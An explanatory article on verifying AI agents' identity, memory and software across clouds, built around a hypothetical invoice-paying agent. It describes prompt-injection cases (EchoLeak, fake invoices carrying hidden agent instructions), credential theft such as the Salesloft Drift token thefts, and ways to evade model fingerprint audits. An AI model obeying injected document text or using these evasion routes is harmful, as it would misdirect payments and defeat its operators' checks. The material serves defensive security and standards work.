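# Agent identity, memory integrity and attestation across clouds: what can and cannot be verified about an AI agent

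## Three things to verify about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps with limited human supervision. It acts through ordinary software tools, such as an email reader, a database query or a payment system. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, and some of that work moves money or changes records at another organisation. Before acting on an agent's request, the recipient therefore needs to know which agent sent it, whether the stored information behind it is sound, and whether the agent runs the expected software on a machine that nobody has tampered with.

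Each of these questions requires different tools. Credentials, which are data that a party presents to prove its identity or permissions, help verify which agent is acting. Authenticated storage and records of origin help verify its memory. Remote attestation, in which a distant party checks signed evidence from the hardware, helps verify the software and the machine. Engineers built most of these tools for conventional programs, and they suit agents less well in several ways.

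### How an agent differs from ordinary software

In a conventional payment program, a programmer wrote the rule that matches an invoice to an order, and text inside an invoice cannot change that rule. In an agent, the language model picks the next tool to call based on all the text in its input, including both the owner's instructions and the invoice. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, points out that a malicious document can therefore redirect an agent without breaking any login. It cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one email caused Microsoft Copilot to leak sensitive data with no action by the user. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The survey finds no meaningful analogue for it in conventional cloud services, which is a little strong, since attackers have inserted database commands into web forms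 for decades. But programmers could fix the web forms by sending commands and data separately, whereas a language model takes in both as one stream of text.

Agents also have memory, which consists of text, facts or records that they store in one session and retrieve in later ones. Conventional services keep records too, but mostly in fixed fields with known uses. An agent accumulates conversation histories, retrieved documents and notes to itself, with no natural limit. A sentence stored in March can influence a payment in June, when nobody remembers where the sentence came from.

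Delegation also needs to be verified. Some agents create sub-agents on their own to handle parts of a task. In a chain of conventional services, each call carries a credential with an explicit list of permissions. Agents instead pass on the user's wishes in prose ("pay what we owe, but nothing we're disputing"), and any agent in the chain can distort them. According to Forough and colleagues, no standard mechanism currently proves that the last action in such a chain stayed within what the user authorised at the start.

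Finally, nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, observes that the same prompt may produce materially different actions on successive runs, so an agent cannot be identified by its behaviour. This unpredictability also makes permissions hard to write. Security engineers try to follow "least privilege", the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks industry how to apply that rule when the required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". In November 2026, the project's page at NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still gave its status as soliciting comments. The page is titled *Software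 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes many of the identity problems with agents as ones the field has had for decades, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and permissions that are far too broad. That seems right for logging in, but most of the new problems arise after a valid login.

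### The invoice agent

One example will serve throughout. A manufacturing company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent's parts sit in three places.

An invoice arrives by email. The agent program, which runs on a virtual machine in cloud A, extracts the text and looks up the supplier in its memory. That memory is a managed database in cloud A, which the cloud provider's staff operate. It holds each supplier's bank account and notes from earlier sessions, such as "bills freight separately". The agent program sends the invoice, the notes and its standing instructions to a language model on GPUs in cloud B, which belongs to a different provider. The model returns a proposed next step, often to have a second agent, the matching agent, compare the invoice with the company's purchase orders. Once the model proposes a payment, the agent program writes an entry to the payment ledger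 in the company's own data centre, and the ledger releases the money through the company's bank.

So the three questions become practical at the ledger. It has to accept or refuse a request that arrives over the network from a machine the company doesn't own and was shaped by a model on another machine the company doesn't own.

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a similar product, which watches an inbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor and drafts the purchase document for a person to review. The invoice agent here also makes the payment, which current official advice would not allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sending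 money to strangers is risky and sensitive, which makes this agent a good test of what verification can achieve.

The crime it invites is also established. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses by email as a colleague or supplier and gets a payment redirected. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from it at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud.

### One misdirected payment

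Suppose the ledger shows a $40,000 payment to a packaging supplier, but the money went to an account the supplier never held. The company's staff start checking the payment.

They begin with identity. Suppose they can establish that the request, which carried the invoice agent's credential, came from the invoice agent and not from a thief with a copy. The request could still be the result of tampering. Someone may have planted a false account number in the agent's memory weeks earlier, causing the genuine agent to pay the wrong account. Or someone may have altered the agent program on its virtual machine, and the altered program could still use the genuine credential.

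Suppose instead that the staff can verify only the agent's memory, and that the supplier's record there is correct and unaltered. A thief with a stolen credential can still write to the ledger directly from a laptop, without using the agent's memory. An altered program can also read the correct account number and send a different one.

Or suppose the hardware evidence shows that the expected program ran, unmodified, on a genuine protected machine. The program may still have paid the wrong account if its memory held the wrong details. Two copies of the same software also produce the same evidence about that software, so a fraudster who rents a machine in cloud A and starts an identical copy of the agent program can show the same software fingerprint. The two copies differ in identity, so the staff must check credentials to tell them apart.

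*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of identities for AI systems, draws part of this distinction. It separates the credential, which proves an identity, from attestation, which proves the integrity of whatever presents the credential. It adds that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough for governance. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) requires that an agent's computation be isolated, its dependencies verifiable, and its actions supervised and attributable. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) requires an identifier that a stranger can check, trust between organisations with no common authority, a way to check the running model and prompt, and a record that ties each action to an identity and a model. Neither list has a separate entry for memory, but it should have one, because a perfectly protected database can still hold a false account number that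 somebody talked the agent into storing.

Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, and the right agent made the payment with sound memory and the expected software, the payment may still be fraudulent. The invoice itself may have contained text that led the model to use a new account.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestation

Almost every mechanism for answering the three questions comes down to a few pieces of cryptography.

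A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one digit of a supplier's account number in the file changes about half of those bits, in no predictable pattern, and finding two different files with the same hash by brute force would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A company that recorded a file's hash last month can hash the file again today and compare the two to see whether it has changed. The recorded hash needs protection too, because if it is stored in the same database as the file, someone who can alter the file can also replace the hash.

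A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. From the private key and a message m, the signer computes a signature s. Anyone with the public key can check s against m, and the check succeeds only if the private key produced s for exactly that m. In practice the signer usually signs a hash of the message, which is shorter. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the message. It doesn't prove that the signer obtained the key legitimately, that the message is true, or that it is recent. An attacker who records a signed payment request can send it again later. To prevent this, the recipient usually issues a nonce, a random number used once, which the signer must include in the message.

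A public key doesn't include its owner's name, so the ledger needs a certificate to link a key to the invoice agent. A certificate is a short document containing a name, a public key and an expiry date, signed by a certificate authority. The authority can be any organisation, department or server whose signature the recipient has decided to accept. When the invoice agent connects, the ledger checks the authority's signature, the dates, and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. Because certificates are public and anybody can present a copy, the ledger also sends a nonce for the agent to sign. If every check succeeds, the checks show that the sender holds the private key that the authority associated with the name "invoice agent". They don't show how carefully the authority verified the agent's identity before issuing the certificate, which depends on the authority's procedures.

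All of that is authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorization separately determines what that party may do. The ledger might correctly authenticate the invoice agent and still refuse a payment of $400,000 because its policy sets a limit of $50,000. Authorization can also fail while authentication works, if an agent's permissions are too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

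Hashes and signatures don't protect data while a program is using it. The data is normally readable in the machine's memory, where whoever runs the machine can look at it or alter it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operating system and operator. Intel's SGX protects selected pieces of an application this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to a GPU, where language models run. To show outsiders what software is loaded, the platform records a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker or cloud provider has certified. The outsider then compares the measurement with a known-good value. This process is called remote attestation, and in outline it uses the same hash, signature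 and certificate as before, but with the key held in hardware. Forough and colleagues stress that a boundary around one component doesn't cover the others, so attesting a confidential VM in cloud A doesn't verify the GPU in cloud B or the ledger at home.

### Who might interfere

How useful a check is depends on who is trying to defeat it. Six adversaries matter for the invoice agent, and they differ mainly in what they can access.

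- Someone who controls a document the agent reads. This person needs no password, only the ability to send an invoice. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, relays a report from the email security firm Sublime Security of an October 2026 fraud campaign, with fake invoices of around $88,000, whose messages also carried hidden instructions for AI agents.
- A thief of credentials. Keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, as NIST complains, and with many kinds of them mere possession is enough. The thief can then write to the ledger without going near the agent.
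- A database administrator, at the company or at cloud A's provider, who can edit or delete the agent's memory. The same person can also restore an old copy, say from before a supplier changed banks, in which every record was once genuine.
- A cloud operator, who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs and separates virtual machines. The operator of cloud A can read and change the memory of an unprotected agent program. The operator of cloud B can read every unprotected prompt, and could quietly swap the language model for another.
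- A person with physical access to a server, such as a technician or a burglar, who can attach equipment to the hardware itself. In the company's own data centre this is likely to be an employee.
- A compromised peer agent. If an attacker takes over the matching agent, it can report that goods arrived when they didn't, under its own valid credential.

Forough and colleagues rank a similar set of attackers by increasing strength, from an external attacker who crafts malicious documents to a compromised agent. TEEs are designed mainly to protect against the cloud operator. They help only partly against a compromised peer, and the survey counts invasive physical attacks as a remaining risk. They do little against malicious documents, because a protected machine will still carry out a plan that a document has hijacked. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to the invoice agent's risks, since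 the attacker with the least access to the system may well have the easiest way to steal money.

Real attackers also combine roles. A cloud provider's employee may have both hypervisor access and a key to the server room, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* allows for several compromised agents working together. It also lists supply-chain attacks, in which the damage is done before installation. A language model poisoned during training will still produce a valid measurement, because the hardware measures whatever it loads. Bad payments can also happen without an attacker. An agent that misreads an invoice and pays it twice can pass every check described here.

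## What counts as the same agent

The ledger lists the sender of the misdirected $40,000 request as "invoice agent". That phrase can refer to at least six things, and any of them can change while others stay the same.

- The registered name is the entry in the company's list of systems that may write to the ledger.
- The running instance is one particular process on a virtual machine in cloud A, which started at some moment and will eventually stop.
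- The software configuration is what the company set up beforehand: the code, the system prompt (standing instructions that go to the model with every request), the tools and the chosen model version.
- The model is the set of trained weights in cloud B that proposes each step. Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same one.
- The operator is the company, which runs the agent and answers for it.
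- The person served is whoever the agent is working for on a given payment, such as the manager who ordered the packaging.

The table follows these through five changes, assuming that the original process keeps running throughout.

| Change | Registered name | Running instance | Configuration | Model | Operator | Person served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff edit the system prompt | same | same | different | same | same | same |
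| The company moves to a newer model | same | same | different | different | same | same |
| Someone replaces the memory | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| The company copies the process to a second machine | same | now two | same | same | same | same |
| The agent creates a sub-agent | company's choice | new | usually different | may be the same | same | same |

An edit to an agent's prompt is easy to miss because the agent keeps its name, process and model. If someone deletes the sentence "pay only accounts already on file", the agent may pay a fraudulent invoice it would have rejected before. A company could use a hash of the whole configuration as the agent's identity, so that every edit produces a new agent that needs approval. This would catch the deleted sentence, but correcting a spelling mistake would also produce a new agent.

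Unlike the other rows, the memory row shows no change in any identity. An agent whose supplier records all came from a fraudster last night still has the same six identities it had yesterday.

A fresh copy of an agent's program can get its own credentials, but a snapshot of the whole virtual machine may include the original's private key. Both processes could then produce valid signatures, and the ledger couldn't tell which one requested a payment. With a sub-agent, the company decides how closely to track it. If the matching agent works under the invoice agent's name, the ledger's records won't show which of the two made a mistake.

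### Software and its instances

Much of the software that controls access to online services works with registered names. OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a password, gives each such program, called a client, a client identifier. In November 2026, the OAuth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identity for programs running across several systems, at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the session examined the assumptions behind client identifiers, and admits that the field has often been imprecise about whether it means a piece of software or one instance of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent.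 What the service contacted by the sub-agent needs to know about it depends on how the service will use that information.

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a company that registers one client identifier for its agent platform, then runs many instances under it, perhaps one per user session or task. Other services receive only the shared identifier, so they can't give one instance fewer permissions, trace a bad action to one session, or block one misbehaving instance without blocking them all. The blog post *client instances are actors not new clients* phrases an investigator's question as "which instance of planner-agent did this, with what key, on whose authority?"

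McGuinness's July 2026 draft, an individual proposal and not a standard, would require an "attester", typically the platform's own control software, to give each instance a unique identifier that lasts as long as the instance does. The attester must not derive the identifier from the instance's cryptographic key, so replacing a key doesn't create a new agent. Optional fields describe the platform, the main model and the machine. If the company changes the main model, the instance keeps its identifier, but the attester has to issue fresh evidence before the instance can obtain more access tokens. The draft has no field for the agent's memory or its system prompt.

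This would help the staff tracing the $40,000 find the session that made the payment and stop that instance while the others carry on. They should be more careful with the model field, which describes how the company configured the instance. The draft lets an instance send individual operations to other models without updating the field. An attester in cloud A can record which model the company chose, but it can't observe what cloud B ran.

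### Permanent and temporary identities

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked industry whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or "ephemeral (e.g. task dependent)". They also asked whether to tie identities to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk by one of the paper's authors. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on the project's resource hub.

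NIST's August blog post also draws on those comments. It recommends that agents have their own unique identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. It finds that companies and identity vendors agree. Short-lived agents are common, it adds, but not everyone who deploys them realises that their credentials should be short-lived too. One respondent, the identity company Spruce Systems (2026), wants every agent to have a unique identifier within its operating environment. It would assign the identity to that environment, as a company allots storage or network access.

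The invoice agent probably needs both kinds. Its spending limit and payment history must belong to an identity that survives a restart, or a crash could reset the monthly limit. The credential for one batch of invoices should expire with the batch, so that a thief who later finds it in a log can't use it. Tying the permanent identity to hardware seems like a mistake, since the company would have to register a new agent whenever cloud A moved the virtual machine.

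Booth and colleagues limit their project to agents inside an enterprise, which the organisation can see and control, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. A supplier that gets a message from the invoice agent faces this harder case, because it has no access to the company's register.

### Which model answered?

The invoice agent sends text to cloud B and gets text back. The reply may include a model name, but the provider's software fills that in. Asking the model doesn't reliably identify it either. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids questions such as "What is your model version?" because a system prompt can easily fake the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that callers of a hosted model lack access to its weights and to the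 machines it runs on. A dishonest provider could bill for an expensive model and use a cheap one. It could do so for only some requests, or recognise an auditor's test questions and send those to the expensive model.

Some sellers appear to substitute a different model without telling the customer. Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many companies' models through one connection, and found silent substitutions among them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models in places where the developers don't sell them. They sent chosen questions to eight models at each of three resellers and compared the answers with a database of known models' answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two resellers, the closest match for "GPT-5" was GLM-4-9B,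 a small open model.

That count is uncertain. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Such a substitution probably wouldn't save a reseller money, so the method may have mistaken one model for another in the same family. In a controlled trial with six endpoints (connections that each offer one model), the same method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The resellers were also unusually disreputable, so the result is weak evidence about large cloud providers.

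A matching fingerprint can also mislead. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the advertised model's fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official service scored 84%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, which would change the configuration but not the model.

#### Testing for occasional substitution

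It's harder to catch a provider that replaces only one reply in ten. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models, and runs a local copy. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply, the local copy gives three numbers: how surprising that token was, s; the surprise it would expect on average at that point, H; and the variance of that surprise, σ². The score for the whole reply is

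z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Replies from the real model should mostly score near zero. Another model will sometimes produce words to which the real model assigns a very low probability, which raises the score.

Honest providers also shift these scores by choosing different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words. But a setting affects every reply, while an occasional substitute model affects only some. So the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The provider fails if the count exceeds a threshold, which the auditor sets by running the real model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In the experiments, the threshold was between five and eight replies out of 200.

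Mei and colleagues applied the test to 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest from the providers' documentation and a short check. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of them. When another model supplied 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests and under $0.16 in fees. Two earlier tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, could not detect that rate of substitution in short replies.

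The test did worst when the advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, was replaced by the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, running on its developer's own platform. With long replies, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. The test also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. It can't distinguish a changed prompt from a changed model, though the invoice agent's owner would want to know about either.

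*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a way to detect a substituted model without access to its weights, by asking for random digits. Language models are bad at producing random digits, and each is biased in its own way. The auditor collects samples from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, trains a classifier on them, and then queries the suspect provider. The paper also calculates how many requests this takes. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, and each of the substitute's replies identifies it with probability q, the chance that m requests all miss it is (1 − εq)<sup>m</sup>. When ε is 0.1 and q is 0.5, 59 requests give a 95% chance of detecting the substitute, assuming that the real model almost never produces a reply that would identify the substitute. For two very similar models, the number of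 requests grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the rate of substitution quadruples the number of requests needed.

In tests on 17 commercial and open models, with 80 queries per audit, the method detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The average covers 218 pairs of models that the method could tell apart reasonably well and leaves out 54 harder pairs, many of them closely related models. The method also picked up differences between honest sellers of the same model. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared one open model across several providers, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attribute this to differences in low-level code and in quantization (rounding the weights to save memory and computing time). The customer has to decide whether a rounded copy counts as "the same model". The company could reasonably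 accept one for reading invoices, provided somebody had tested it.

A provider determined to cheat could also give a weaker model extra training so that it passes fingerprint checks as a stronger one, as happened in earlier research that Zhang, Zhang and Qin mention. The provider might also learn to spot requests for random digits, since they look nothing like invoices. Mei and colleagues' method uses ordinary prompts, which should be harder to single out.

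A more basic limit is that all these tests assess a provider from a batch of replies, so a good result last week doesn't identify the model that proposed the $40,000 payment. Getting evidence about a single reply would require cloud B's cooperation.

### Reasons to identify agents less

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent overspends or leaks confidential information, somebody has to work out who was involved, what authority they had and what they did. Access control also requires identity, since a service can't limit or block an agent it doesn't recognise, and an audit requires records that can be traced to a particular instance.

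The objection to an identifier that works everywhere is that it also lets services combine their records about a person. Websites already track people, but an agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history does. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited some airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in that transaction needs all of those facts, but several companies could assemble them if the agent had a stable identifier.

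The invoice agent needs less privacy, and it has no good reason to be anonymous inside the company. But if two packaging suppliers received the same identifier, they could discover that they share a customer and work out how the company divides its orders.

One remedy is to use a different identifier with each service. Each service could still recognise the agent when it returned, limit what it does and block it. But services could no longer warn one another about the agent, so if one blocked it for fraud, it could start again with the next. Someone, most likely the operator, would also have to keep a list connecting the identifiers, and anyone with a claim against the agent would then depend on the operator's records and its willingness to open them. These drawbacks matter for a $40,000 payment but hardly matter for a question about opening hours, where the service may not need to identify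 the agent at all.

A service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, as Flanagan notes. Similarly, in McGuinness's draft, evidence about the agent's machine goes to the server that issues access tokens, and by default that server doesn't pass it on.

Many people currently get neither privacy nor accountability. According to NIST, sharing one's own password with an agent has quickly become common. The service then knows whose account is being used but may not know that an agent is using it.

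## How an agent proves its identity within an organisation

The quickest way to connect the invoice agent to the payment ledger is to paste a secret into its settings. This could be an accounts clerk's own password or an API key, a long random string that the ledger accepts in place of a login. NIST warns against both in its August 2026 blog post.

If the agent logs in as the clerk, the ledger records every payment as the clerk's. If $40,000 goes missing, the clerk can plausibly deny sending it, and the company can't show otherwise. NIST considers this a particular problem in finance and health care, which depend on "non-repudiation", meaning that nobody can credibly disown a transaction. The same problem arises without password sharing when an agent runs on the clerk's laptop under the clerk's account. The agent can open whatever the clerk can, and the company struggles to keep a central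 register of its agents. NIST still expects such local agents to persist, and recommends running them inside a hardened harness (the software around the model) or a sandbox that restricts what they can access.

An agent that uses an API key at least doesn't impersonate the clerk, and NIST says a key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. But anyone who has a copy of the key can use the whole interface. The alternative is to give the agent program its own name and a credential that expires quickly, and to automate the process so that no person handles a secret.

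### Issuing a credential to the invoice agent

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for doing this with workloads. A workload is a running piece of software that has its own identity, as distinct from a human user. Every SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, which covers the systems that rely on one issuer, and a path that the organisation chooses. The invoice agent's might be:

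`spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/invoice-agent`

If the path doesn't mention cloud A, the name can stay the same after a move to another provider. The company must then deliver a credential for that name to the right process. The steps below follow SPIRE, an open-source implementation of SPIFFE.

1. An engineer registers a rule with the issuer, which is a server that the company runs. The rule might assign the name to any process in the company's account at cloud A that runs under the user account "invoice", from a program file with a particular hash.
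2. A small helper program starts on the virtual machine. It sends the issuer a document, signed by cloud A, that identifies the machine.
3. The agent program starts and requests a credential from the helper, over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password. The helper gets the details of the requesting process from the operating system and compares them with the rule.
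4. The helper generates a new key pair and sends the public key to the issuer. The issuer signs a certificate that links this key to the agent's name for, say, one hour, and the helper passes the certificate and the private key to the agent program.
5. The agent program connects to the ledger using mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that secures web pages, and normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides present one, and each signs data that includes fresh random numbers, which proves that it can use the matching private key now.
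6. The ledger checks that the company's issuer signed the certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the name is on the ledger's list of permitted writers.
7. Before the hour is up, the helper repeats the process with a new key.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, uses the term "posture assessment" for the checks made before an agent is issued credentials. These checks may include evidence from the machine's hardware, but the draft doesn't require any particular kind of evidence.

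The company no longer has to paste a secret, but it now relies on cloud A to identify the machine and on the operating system to identify the process. Someone with administrator rights on the virtual machine can read the private key from the agent program's memory. If the engineer left the hash out of the rule, an altered copy of the program will receive a genuine certificate and a new one every hour. Even if the rule includes the hash, checking it usually wouldn't reveal an edit to the system prompt or a false supplier record, because neither is part of the program file.

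Certificates aren't always convenient, so there are also tokens that do a similar job. The IETF's WIMSE group has drafted one called a Workload Identity Token. The invoice agent's might contain these fields, with the issuer's signature over all of them:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | https://issuer.manufacturer.example | The issuer |
| sub | spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/invoice-agent | The workload's name |
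| exp | 7 December 2026, 11:00 UTC | The time when the token expires |
| jti | 9f3c71 | A serial number for this token |
| cnf | A public key | The key that the sender must prove it holds |

This token contains no spending limit, no supplier and no person. The ledger has to look up separately what the invoice agent may do.

SPIFFE also offers a simpler token, the JWT-SVID, which isn't tied to a key. It is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so a company can adopt SPIFFE and still send credentials that a thief could use.

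### What a thief gains from each credential

An ordinary OAuth access token is also a bearer token. It improves on an API key because it expires and can carry limits, such as permission to read purchase orders but not change them. But an agent often also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief who gets an unprotected refresh token may be able to do the same for months.

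Mutual TLS credentials are much harder to steal, because the certificate is public and the private key never crosses the network. But many companies put a proxy or load balancer in front of a service, and that machine often ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one. The ledger would then receive the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting the proof of identity inside the request in such cases, since the proof can pass through the proxy intact.

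An agent can prove its identity with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth. When the agent requests an access token, it also sends a public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, puts a hash of that public key into the token. For each later request, the agent signs a short proof containing the request's method and web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the proof is recent and that its key matches the hash in the token. Engineers call such tokens "sender-constrained", and NIST expects DPoP to make many kinds of token theft useless.

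| Credential | What the thief must copy | What the thief can then do |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The key | Anything the key permits, from any machine, until somebody replaces it |
| Bearer token | The token | Anything the token permits, until it expires |
| Mutual TLS certificate | The private key | Pose as the agent until the certificate expires |
| DPoP token | The token and the private key | Pose as the agent until the token expires |

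A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which is a weakness for payments. A thief who obtains a token and an unused proof could attach them to a payment with a different account number, sent to the same URL, within the short time that the ledger accepts the proof. WIMSE's profile of HTTP Message Signatures prevents this by having the agent sign a hash of the body too. That seems worth the extra work for the ledger.

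None of these methods stops an attacker who controls the agent's machine. Kasselman and colleagues suggest storing private keys in dedicated hardware where possible, which makes the keys hard to copy. The attacker could still use the hardware to sign payment requests while in control of the machine.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft, a sales software company, sells an AI chat agent called Drift. Many of its customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their own customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025, attackers stole access and refresh tokens associated with Drift (The Hacker News, 2025). According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, they used the tokens to systematically export large volumes of data from Salesforce from at least August 8 to August 18. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially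 affected organisations.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) says it learned on August 23 that someone had got into its Salesforce system, which holds its customer support cases. Most of the data was contact details and routine correspondence, but customers sometimes paste access tokens into support messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens, according to the statement quoted in Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

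The stolen bearer tokens gave the attackers access to other credentials. Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that they took the data to harvest such credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* relays Google's finding that the attackers went beyond Salesforce and read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

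Once the attackers had the tokens, they could use them without fooling Drift's language model or going through Drift at all. Sender-constrained tokens would have helped only if the attackers could not also get the private keys, and a service that keeps its customers' tokens and keys in one database could lose both together. Shortening the lifetimes of the access tokens alone would have done little, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens.

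### Treating agents as workloads

The tools to avoid much of this existed before AI agents did. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo complains that proposals for agent identity kept reinventing them: "We don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Lombardo, an identity specialist at Amazon's cloud division, wrote the draft mentioned earlier (Kasselman and colleagues) with engineers from five other companies, including OpenAI and Okta. The WIMSE group adopted that draft, and by September 2026 a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it.

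The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is a conceptual model, not a product. It rests on the claim that an agent is a workload. The invoice agent, for example, calls the ledger as any other program would. The July 2026 version therefore defines no new protocol and uses SPIFFE and WIMSE for names and credentials, OAuth for permissions, and OpenID's Shared Signals Framework for warnings between systems, such as a warning that someone has revoked a session.

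It does require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE one, and each credential to have an expiry time. Logs must record the agent, the person or system it acted for, the action requested and the decision, in a form that reveals tampering. It calls static API keys an "antipattern" and forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials.

Some commercial services already support parts of this. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake let workloads log in with credentials from their own organisation's issuer instead of a static key. If cloud B offered the same, the invoice agent could call the language model without storing a key in a configuration file.

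The draft also leaves a good deal open:

- **Turning a task into permissions.** Somebody has to translate "pay what we owe, but nothing we're disputing" into specific permissions before the agent requests them. The draft puts that step out of scope.
- **Approval in the middle of a task.** An existing protocol, CIBA, can send an approval request to a person's phone, but the requesting program has to start the process. This fits poorly when the need for approval emerges partway through. Lombardo points to a newer proposal in which the service, here the ledger, issues a signed challenge for the specific operation.
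- **Policy and compliance.** Each organisation writes its own rules and decides how to measure whether it follows them.
- **Evidence before issue.** One company could check hardware evidence and another only the name of a user account, and both could follow the draft.

The last of these seems most serious for anyone outside the company, because credentials that look alike can be based on very different checks.

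#### Objections in review

Yaron Sheffer, who works on several WIMSE specifications, supported the project but wrote a long critical review in June 2026, reproduced in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (Bu, 2026). His main complaint was that the draft never explains when an agent needs OAuth in addition to a WIMSE credential. Within one company, the ledger can verify the agent's name and check its own list without an authorization server. Sheffer suggested making that the baseline and adding OAuth only when the agent has to show on whose behalf it is acting. At a meeting that month, he compared the draft to a "shopping list of standards", according to the minutes (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). The July version explains what OAuth adds but still doesn't state when a company can do without it.

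Sheffer also objected that the model suits software a company builds and runs itself much better than agents it rents from a vendor. The company may be unable to inspect a rented agent, install a credential in it or control when it shuts down. The July version has no section on this. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a separate proposal by an Anthropic engineer, covers part of the problem by adapting AIMS to platforms that host many agents per customer. The platform signs a statement of each agent's identity.

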